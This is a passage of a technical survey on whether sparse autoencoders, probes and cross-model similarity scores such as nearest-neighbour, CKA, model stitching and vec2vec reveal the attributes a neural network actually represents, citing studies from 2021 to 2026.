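Even with every setting fixed, the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They then paired the features of two runs to maximize the average similarity, measured as the cosine of the angle between two directions. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

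The runs shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30 per cent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a run appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the unshared features still made sense. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model's explanation of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for accuracy. The feature matched with it in the other run responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages, and the two had a similarity of 0.10. Shared features had better explanations on average, but a researcher who finds no feature for an attribute in one autoencoder cannot conclude that the model lacks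 the attribute.

Agreement between runs also depends on the settings. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced it, while longer training increased it. ReLU autoencoders agreed more than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with ReLU and smaller dictionaries found that runs shared more than 90 per cent of their features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

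Two runs can capture the same information and still have a low share of features in common. A feature that merges three equally strong attributes has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with a separate feature for any one of them, so it would count as unshared even if the other dictionary contained all three. This resembles the size and brightness problem in disentanglement theory.

High agreement can also be misleading. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched autoencoder features between neighbouring layers of the language model Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the autoencoders' developers that all of them had started from the same seed, which probably contributed to the match.

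### What changes as the dictionary grows

If a large enough dictionary contained all of a model's features, making it even larger would not matter. Leask and colleagues tested this on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. It improved when an added feature captured information the smaller dictionary had missed, and got worse when the feature duplicated information already there.

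Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When this phrase appeared, the smallest dictionary's reconstruction error rose by 0.589, about twice as much as the second-smallest's. Across the eight dictionaries, the error fell with every doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14. The last doubling reduced it from 1.21, so even the second-largest dictionary was incomplete.

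Other features in the larger dictionaries looked like combinations of features from the smaller ones. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary instead of on the network's activations. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that begin with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five candidates 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

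However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. "Einstein" may therefore include something that no combination of these parts captures, perhaps facts about Einstein that don't apply to other famous German scientists. The parts may not be basic either, because the sparse autoencoder that found them could have merged several attributes into one. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose one that suits the task. They studied two language models and did not test the largest dictionaries that AI companies have trained.

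### Common concepts and rare ones

For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained some of those very large dictionaries to extract features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Leask and colleagues report that a larger dictionary had features for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. The loss formula may explain this difference. If all concepts move the activations equally far and each needs its own feature, a dictionary of $m$ features reduces the loss most by covering the $m$ most common concepts. If the frequency of the $m$-th most common concept is also proportional to $1/m$, as is roughly true of words in English, doubling the dictionary's size halves the frequency that a concept needs to get a feature.

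However, common combinations can also take up places in the dictionary. In the example of colours and shapes with $\lambda = 0.1$, adding a feature for blue squares to the six basic ones lowers the loss by about 0.056 each time a blue square appears, because one feature is active instead of two. Adding a feature for a new concept that moves the activations by a distance of 1 lowers the loss by about 0.90 each time the concept appears. The blue-square feature therefore lowers the average loss more if blue squares are more than about 16 times as common as the new concept. A larger dictionary could fill up with special cases of common concepts and still omit a rare one.

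The sparser dictionary would also switch off "blue" and "square" whenever "blue square" is active. Researchers have seen this in language models. Paulo and Belrose describe a general feature for words that start with L, which may be inactive for "lion" when there is also a specific feature for that word. Someone looking only at the general feature could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know "lion" starts with L.

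Runs with different seeds give mixed evidence on frequency. In the nine runs on Pythia, the features that were active most often tended to appear in every run, and those active least often tended to appear in only one. The pattern did not hold between these extremes, and many unshared features were active more often than shared ones. The comparison also includes only features that an autoencoder found. To measure how likely a concept is to get a feature, researchers would have to choose concepts first, count how often each occurs in the data, and then look for matching features.

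### The shapes that each type of autoencoder can find

An autoencoder can miss a common and prominent attribute because of the attribute's geometry. Suppose a layer encodes a ball's speed as a position along one direction, with slow balls at 1, medium ones at 2 and fast ones at 3. A ReLU feature is active wherever $w \cdot x + b > 0$, which along a line means everywhere above a threshold or everywhere below it. A single feature can therefore pick out the fast balls or the slow ones, but not the medium ones.

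In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) work out such restrictions for several types of autoencoder. In ReLU autoencoders and a variant called JumpReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ most strongly activated features, so whether a feature is active depends on the others, which allows more flexible boundaries. But TopK uses the same number of features for every input, even though some concepts vary in many more ways than others.

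To test the first restriction, they trained autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, where each cluster stood for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster on the outside perfectly, with an F1 score of 1. For a cluster closer to the centre, which no straight line could separate from the rest, the score never exceeded 0.5, the same score a feature would get if it were active for that cluster and two others that were equally common.

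Another experiment used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions of variation. TopK explained at least 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. A researcher who set $k$ to 40 would therefore describe the simpler concepts well and the more complex ones poorly, and might mistake this difference for a property of the model.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an autoencoder, SpaDE, that avoids both restrictions. Its features respond to the distance between the activations and a set of learned reference points, and the number of active features can vary. It identified both the outer and the inner cluster perfectly. They also tested it on DINOv2, an image encoder, with photographs from ten categories. SpaDE's best features matched single categories more closely than the best features of the other autoencoders, and a few, such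 as those for French horns and petrol pumps, matched perfectly.

The tests favour SpaDE to some extent, because its designers built it for the two properties they were testing. It also assumes that distance separates concepts. In all of these experiments, each input belonged to only one concept, but a ball can be red, fast and close to the edge of the table at once, so the results do not show how well SpaDE would separate the attributes of a world model.

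### Interpretable features in untrained networks

An autoencoder may find features that people can interpret even if the model did not learn them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used it to judge which highlighted words had really activated the feature.

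In many settings, the explanations were about equally accurate for trained and random networks. Only the smallest models showed a larger gap. But most features from the random networks responded to a single word or fragment, such as "trainers", or "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". Features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, and some of these features also had accurate explanations.

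A control experiment helps explain the high scores. A language model normally gives every occurrence of a token the same initial vector. When Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence a new random vector but kept the trained model's other weights, the accuracy of the explanations fell almost to chance. Consistent vectors are therefore probably enough to produce features for single words, and random layers do not destroy these features. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, such features are not evidence of a learned world model, because a simple function could compute them directly from the input.

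Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores do not show autoencoders finding more in trained networks than in random ones, which leaves open whether they do. They cite a chess study by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained transformer than from a random one. Chess may be different because many useful concepts about a position, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, do not correspond to a single token and may not be rare. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the related question of whether autoencoders beat random baselines.

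### A search for knowledge that found "banana"

Other label-free methods look for one particular attribute and try to identify it by its logical structure. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, which aims to find what a language model knows to be true. The researcher turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in each answer. A probe assigns them the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimises

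$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both answers a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues expected few attributes other than truth to fit this pattern.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the contrast-consistent search (CCS) loss by detecting any yes-or-no attribute of the questions. For example, let $h$ be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 otherwise. A probe that outputs $p^+ = h$ when the question is paired with "yes" and $p^- = 1 - h$ when it is paired with "no" makes both terms of the loss zero, so it scores as well as a probe that detects truth. Which attribute the probe finds depends on the learner's inductive bias and on what stands out in the activations.

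Farquhar and colleagues tested whether film reviews could be classified as positive or negative using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. With ordinary prompts, contrast-consistent search and two standard methods, principal component analysis and clustering, all did well. The team then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, which is chance. The two standard methods now separated "Banana" from "Shed", as did many runs of contrast-consistent search, some of them perfectly. A probe trained on labelled reviews still worked well, so the model had not lost the information about the reviews.

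A more realistic distraction had a similar effect. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the methods may only have detected whether the answer at the end repeated her word, rather than finding a representation of what she believes.

The results varied more when Alice's opinion was implicit. Instead of her opinion, the prompt included an explanation that she always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. The two standard methods mostly still gave the right answer.

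Future methods could add requirements that truth satisfies and "Banana" does not. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because representing what many people and groups believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs could be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Researchers can also look for features in single neurons, without training an autoencoder or a probe, but what they find can still depend on the inputs they choose. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked at the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT. Among questions from Quora, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking objects out of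 bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these data sets would have found a clear meaning and had no reason to doubt it.

The team then examined 25 neurons and 33 random directions in activation space. For each one, two people read the ten sentences in a given data set that activated it most. These sets were mixed in with random sets of ten sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both readers found a pattern |
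|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% |
| Random directions | 82% |
| Random choice | 14% |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons, so a pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron most is no evidence that the network uses that neuron for a particular concept. Across four data sets, the average neuron showed 2.5 different patterns.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Each data set occupies its own region, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, but what they share depends on the region.

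Some directions have a more general meaning. The team checked whether words became steadily more or less frequent along a neuron's range of activation. This was true of 27.0 per cent of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7 per cent in the Wikipedia passages, but only 7.4 per cent in both, compared with about 6.1 per cent expected if the two data sets were unrelated. But in about four fifths of the pairs that qualified in both, the word's frequency changed in the same direction, compared with half expected by chance. A researcher therefore needs several data sets to tell which patterns are general.

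### Stability and coexisting descriptions

Still, in the nine runs on Pythia, about 65 per cent of a run's features appeared in at least one other run, and those that appeared in more runs tended to have better explanations. Researchers can train several autoencoders and concentrate on the features they share. But recurrence alone does not show that a model learned a feature, because features for single words might also recur in untrained networks.

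Researchers have also tried to make autoencoders more stable. In 2024, Marks and colleagues improved TopK autoencoders by training two with different seeds and pushing them to agree (cited in Paulo and Belrose). An ordinary autoencoder can learn directions far from any real activations, which Hindupur and colleagues mention as a possible cause of instability. The archetypal autoencoder, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues proposed in 2025 for large vision models, limits this by requiring each direction in the dictionary to be a weighted average of real activations. SpaDE includes a term that pulls its reference points towards the data for a similar reason.

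A stable dictionary can still be wrong. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time on the same data, but it can miss an attribute that the network computes perfectly. Anchoring a dictionary to real activations also makes it depend more on the data the researcher collects. If no picture in the sample contains snow, an average of their activations is unlikely to point towards snow.

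A different reply is that several descriptions of the same activations can be valid at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes dictionaries that treat concepts as directions from those that treat them as points. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which either kind of dictionary can describe. A dictionary of directions can cover the plane of the circle with three features and represent each day, including Tuesday, as a combination of them. A dictionary of points can give each day its own feature and describe anything in between as a weighted average.

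If this is right, the number of features an attribute gets is a poor measure of how much a model privileges it. The days of the week get three features in one dictionary and seven in the other, although the network is the same. But the arrangement of the days in a circle is a fact about the network, because a description that put them in a random order would fit the activations badly.

The dependence on method matters less if researchers use autoencoders only to suggest attributes. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites, recommend autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts and not for acting on known ones. A dictionary that is incomplete and differs from run to run can still be useful for discovery if researchers then test its suggestions on new data with probes and interventions.

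## Comparing models trained separately

Comparing networks trained by different people can test the trainer's influence, while comparing autoencoders on one network tests the interpreter's tools. If the networks represent the same attributes even though their trainers made different choices, the world or the task probably has more influence than the trainers on which attributes are represented. Large models resemble each other more than chance would predict, but the resemblance is much weaker in fine detail, and their trainers have often made similar choices.

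### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and captions are like shadows of the same events. A model that learns from either has to account for those events, so Huh and colleagues expect models to become more alike as they improve.

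"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect separately trained models to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the possibilities further.

Their mathematical argument covers an idealised world of separate events, where each event has its own image and its own caption. A contrastive learner is trained to tell observations that occur close together from unrelated ones. With enough data, its embeddings $f$ satisfy

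$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that $a$ and $b$ occur close together and $c$ is a constant. If two events occur together eight times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is $\log 8 + c$, whether the model sees pictures of them or reads about them.

Real observations omit some information about the world. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a touch model and a vision model could not converge on colour. They suggest that in such cases the models can become only as similar as the information shared by their inputs allows.

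### How the nearest-neighbour score works

To measure similarity, Huh and colleagues give two models the same $n$ inputs and find each input's $k$ nearest neighbours in each model's activations. If $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours for input $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

the average share of neighbours that the models have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use pictures for one and the matching captions for the other.

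Suppose two models each represent a red ball, a red cube, a blue ball and a blue cube as points. In model A, colour and shape vary along directions at right angles, with the two colours 2 units apart and the two shapes 1 unit apart. Model B has the same layout, except that the colours are 1 unit apart and the shapes are 2 units apart.

| Picture | Nearest neighbour in A | Nearest neighbour in B |
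|---|---|---|
| Red ball | Red cube | Blue ball |
| Red cube | Red ball | Blue cube |
| Blue ball | Blue cube | Red ball |
| Blue cube | Blue ball | Red cube |

With $k = 1$ the score is 0, even though a probe could read both attributes from both models. With $k = 2$ the score is 1, because each picture's neighbours in both models are the two pictures that differ from it in one attribute, even though colour is more prominent in A and shape in B. A single score is therefore not enough to determine whether two models represent the same attributes or give them the same prominence.

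Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Those that solved many of 19 classification tasks resembled each other more than those that solved few. They then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, with $k = 10$. For each pair of models, they scored every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Better language models tended to have higher scores, up to 0.16. At 0.16, two models shared an average of 1.6 of 10 neighbours, compared with 0.1 of 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment.

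### Correcting the scores for chance

Other similarity scores can be high even for unrelated models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows this for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common score that measures whether pairs of inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. Some of these similarities match by chance, and the expected score for unrelated activations grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also look more alike when researchers report the highest score across all layer pairs, because having more pairs makes a high score by chance more likely.

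To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, and repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find a threshold $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

If the raw score is 0.50 and the threshold 0.45, for example, the calibrated score is only 0.09.

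Calibration lowered the correlation between the CKA similarity of vision and language models and how good the language model was from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The expected nearest-neighbour score for unrelated models is $k/(n-1)$, which does not depend on their width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. Calibration does not remove the bias towards simple attributes described earlier, because two networks that share only an easy attribute are still more alike than chance would predict.

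*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on distances, while the neighbour score covers only close pairs and ignores distances. To separate these two differences, the paper adds a score that covers the whole data set but ignores distances. This score connects all inputs in each model by the shortest possible network of links and counts the links that both networks contain. The agreement also remained after calibration and generally rose with the models' capacity. When the lengths of the shared links also had to match, agreement weakened and the upward trend flattened, both for close neighbours and for the whole data set.

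If model A placed different colours 10 units apart instead of 2, each picture would have the same neighbours in the same order, but colour would be more prominent, with its share of the variance rising from 80 to 99 per cent.

### Testing on millions of pictures

In a small collection, two models can agree on the nearest neighbour of a car picture just because only one other picture shows a car. With many cars in the collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compares the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA and uses this example to explain why the score falls as the collection grows.

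| Size of the collection | Score with $k = 1$ | Score with $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The scores are still far above the level expected by chance, which is less than one in a million for the larger collection. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement, so the larger collection was not the only cause of the fall.

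The score stayed stable when $k$ was always a hundredth of the collection. In the largest collection, that is 150,000 neighbours for each picture, enough to include many different cars. The models thus agree on broad categories but much less on which members of a category are most alike. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), which aligns different kinds of data without paired examples, also warns that scores with different $k$ and sample sizes are hard to compare.

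Captions leave out many visual details, which could explain the disagreement. To test this, Koepke and colleagues gave language models longer descriptions of photographs. Agreement with vision models rose at first but stalled at 100 to 250 words. By one measure, which compares the order of all the distances, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models. They conclude that language and vision models both represent the fine detail consistently but arrange it differently. If so, the models would differ more in how prominent they make attributes such as pose and make than in whether they represent them, though the study did not measure individual attributes.

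They also tested whether newer language models continued the upward trend. Similarity to DINOv2 levelled off when they measured the models by scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, but the trend partly continued when they used two tests of ordinary language prediction.

### World models with different visual encoders

The models in these studies represent pictures or texts, but most do not predict how an environment changes. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models that do. Each model has a fixed visual encoder and a six-layer transformer that predicts the encoder's next output from earlier outputs and actions. The researchers changed only the encoder and kept the transformer design, data and objective the same. Four of the encoders were DINOv2 models of different sizes. The team also used SigLIP, which was trained to match pictures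 with text; MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of pictures; and ResNet, a convolutional network. The tasks included steering through a maze, pushing an object and moving a rope.

Li, Ma and colleagues compared each transformer with the one trained on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, which planned best overall. Over ten passes through the data, the neighbour scores for SigLIP and MAE rose in most environments. The encoders' outputs were already somewhat alike, but after one pass the transformers were usually less alike than those outputs. Their similarity often rose again by the tenth pass, so they did not simply inherit it from the encoders. It did not keep rising steadily with longer training.

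The ResNet model stayed the least similar. It was also the worst planner in most environments, but poor performance does not fully explain its low similarity. In the simplest maze, its similarity was still the lowest even though it succeeded in 76 per cent of cases, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models. The shared prediction task therefore did not remove the effect of the choice of encoder.

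### Joining halves of different models

A high neighbour score does not show that one model could use another's representations. Model stitching tests this by feeding the early layers of one network into the later layers of another. If $f$ and $g$ are the two networks and the cut comes after layer $k$, the stitched network is

$$x \rightarrow f_1 \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow f_k \rightarrow h \rightarrow g_{k+1} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow g_m,$$

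where $h$ is a small adapter. Researchers train the adapter and leave the rest unchanged.

Li, Ma and colleagues joined the first three layers of one transformer to the last three of another. They trained one small network to connect the halves and a second to convert the output. The table gives the percentage of planning tasks that each model solved in two environments, a maze and a room divided by a wall.

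| First half | Second half | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | DINOv2 (unstitched) | 100 | 90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP (unstitched) | 100 | 86 |
| MAE | MAE (unstitched) | 88 | 56 |
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

In the maze, all the stitched models worked fairly well. In the wall environment, those whose first half came from MAE failed almost completely. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE's weaker planning. But the unstitched MAE model solved 56 per cent of the wall tasks (the paper's text gives 66), so its first half must pass on enough information for its second half to plan. The failures suggest that the adapter could not translate this information for the other models.

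The paper also reports a retention score, which divides a stitched model's success rate by the product of the two original rates. This score makes the results look better than they are. For SigLIP and MAE in the wall environment, it is $0.50/(0.86 \times 0.56) = 1.04$, as if stitching had not reduced performance, although the stitched model did worse than either original. A useful control would be a stitched model with an untrained first half, which would show how much the adapters can achieve on their own.

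### Translating embeddings without paired examples

An adapter usually learns from pairs of activations for the same input. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated embeddings between text models without any pairs. Their method, vec2vec, takes one model's embeddings of a million texts and another model's embeddings of a million different texts, and learns to translate in both directions. Training mainly requires that translated embeddings be hard to tell from real ones, that translating an embedding there and back return the original, and that the similarities between embeddings be preserved.

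The method is like lining up two unlabelled maps of a country by the shape of its coast. This would fail for a perfectly round country because every rotation would fit equally well, as every rotation does for two independent Gaussian attributes. The method's success is therefore evidence that the clouds of embeddings have similar, irregular shapes.

Jha and colleagues tested a translation by checking whether the correct embedding was the closest of 8,192 candidates. Between models that started from different language models, it was the closest in 82 to 100 per cent of cases with translation and in none without it. Three of the models, E5, GTE and Stella, all started from BERT. Between any two of these, the correct embedding was the closest in at least 99 per cent of cases even without translation. Their similarity may come from this common origin, so it is not evidence of independent convergence.

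The translations learned from questions and Wikipedia answers also worked well on most tweets, but were much less reliable on medical records. Accuracy from the model GTR to E5 fell from 84 per cent on the original kind of text to 1 per cent on medical records, although it stayed above 50 per cent between some other pairs. Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models trained on the same kind of data with the same objective, so even complete success would not show that different objectives lead to the same attributes.

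### The same picture from different internal structures

Networks that behave identically can also be organised very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an experiment in which networks evolved without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that does the same calculation, then trained another network to draw the same skull using gradient descent, the standard training method.

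Each neuron's responses across all positions form a picture, so the team could see how the networks built up the skull. The evolved network came close to what they call a unified factored representation, in which each regularity has one mechanism and unrelated regularities have separate mechanisms. For example, a single neuron can make a picture symmetrical by responding the same way to matching positions on the left and right. The trained network had a fractured entangled representation, in which parts of one regularity were scattered over separate mechanisms that also affected unrelated parts of the picture. When the team varied individual weights, the evolved network was much better at changing one meaningful feature at a time.

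The skulls illustrate Braun and colleagues' result that similar functions do not guarantee similar representations. They also suggest that a shared training method may be one cause of convergence. The Platonic studies did not vary the method, since practically all the models they compared were trained by gradient descent. But the networks that draw the skulls are tiny, and each learns only one picture. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models are also fractured. Their comparison does not show that two networks trained by gradient descent would differ from each other.

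### Language models from different developers

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked a range of popular language models to describe a large number of politically relevant people in all six official languages of the United Nations, and compared how favourable the descriptions were. Models from the United States differed from each other in how they evaluated people associated with progressive values. Chinese models aimed at an international audience differed from those aimed at a domestic one. Buyl and colleagues conclude that a model's ideological stance appears to reflect its creators' worldview.

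This is evidence that the developer affects the output, but the study did not examine activations. Two models might represent the same facts about a politician, including who supports and opposes her, and differ only in the tone that later training rewarded. They might also have learned different facts from different texts. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which training data and prompt language influenced a model's measured political bias, so comparisons between developers have to use the same prompt language. To find out whether the representations differ, researchers could train probes on each model for facts such as a politician's party, and for how favourably different groups see her.

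### Why agreement does not show neutrality

Models that agree may have the same biases. For example, two PokeWorld models trained to predict only images would both leave out stiffness. The ugly duckling theorem also rules out the possibility that models agree because they have no preferences among attributes.

Separately trained models may share biases that don't come from the world itself. Koepke and colleagues consider it unsurprising that models trained on overlapping internet data agree on broad categories. Of the 78 vision models that Huh and colleagues compared, 49 had the same architecture and contrastive objective and differed mainly in their training images. They also acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and choose designs that suit the available hardware, both of which could make models more alike. Natural latents could make models agree regardless of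 such choices, but nobody has shown that the similarity scores measure them.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that scores based on correlation cannot solve the "disjunction problem" of telling what a state represents when several things reliably occur with it. In the films of rolling balls, red balls are always fast. Two models with identical activations might both represent colour, both represent speed, or both represent "red or fast", and the score would be 1 in every case. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, partly because a probability distribution over events is not itself a representation that models could converge on.

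### An experiment that could separate the causes

To separate these causes, a researcher would have to train models that differ in one respect at a time. She could first train a reference model on images from a simulator like PokeWorld, where she knows every attribute. She would then train other models, changing the architecture, the objective, the recordings or the simulated world, for example by making stiff objects slide further after a push. She would measure each attribute separately in every model. The table shows invented probe scores on a common set of test films.

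| Model | Position | Stiffness | Floor colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Different architecture | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Must also predict touch | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Trained only on films with grey floors | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Stiff objects slide further | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In these results, none of the trainer's three choices affects position. Floor colour depends on which films the trainer collected, and stiffness depends on both the objective and the world. An overall similarity score would combine these three findings into one number.

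She would also need to measure prominence and use, include untrained networks, and check that the trained models predict equally well. Ideally, she would train every combination of choices, because the effect of one may depend on another. Two architectures, two objectives, two sets of recordings and two worlds give 16 combinations, and training each with five random seeds gives 80 models. At seven minutes per model, as in PokeWorld, the training would take a little over nine hours on one graphics processor. Doing the same with large language models would be far too expensive, so researchers mostly have to compare existing models that differ in many ways at once.
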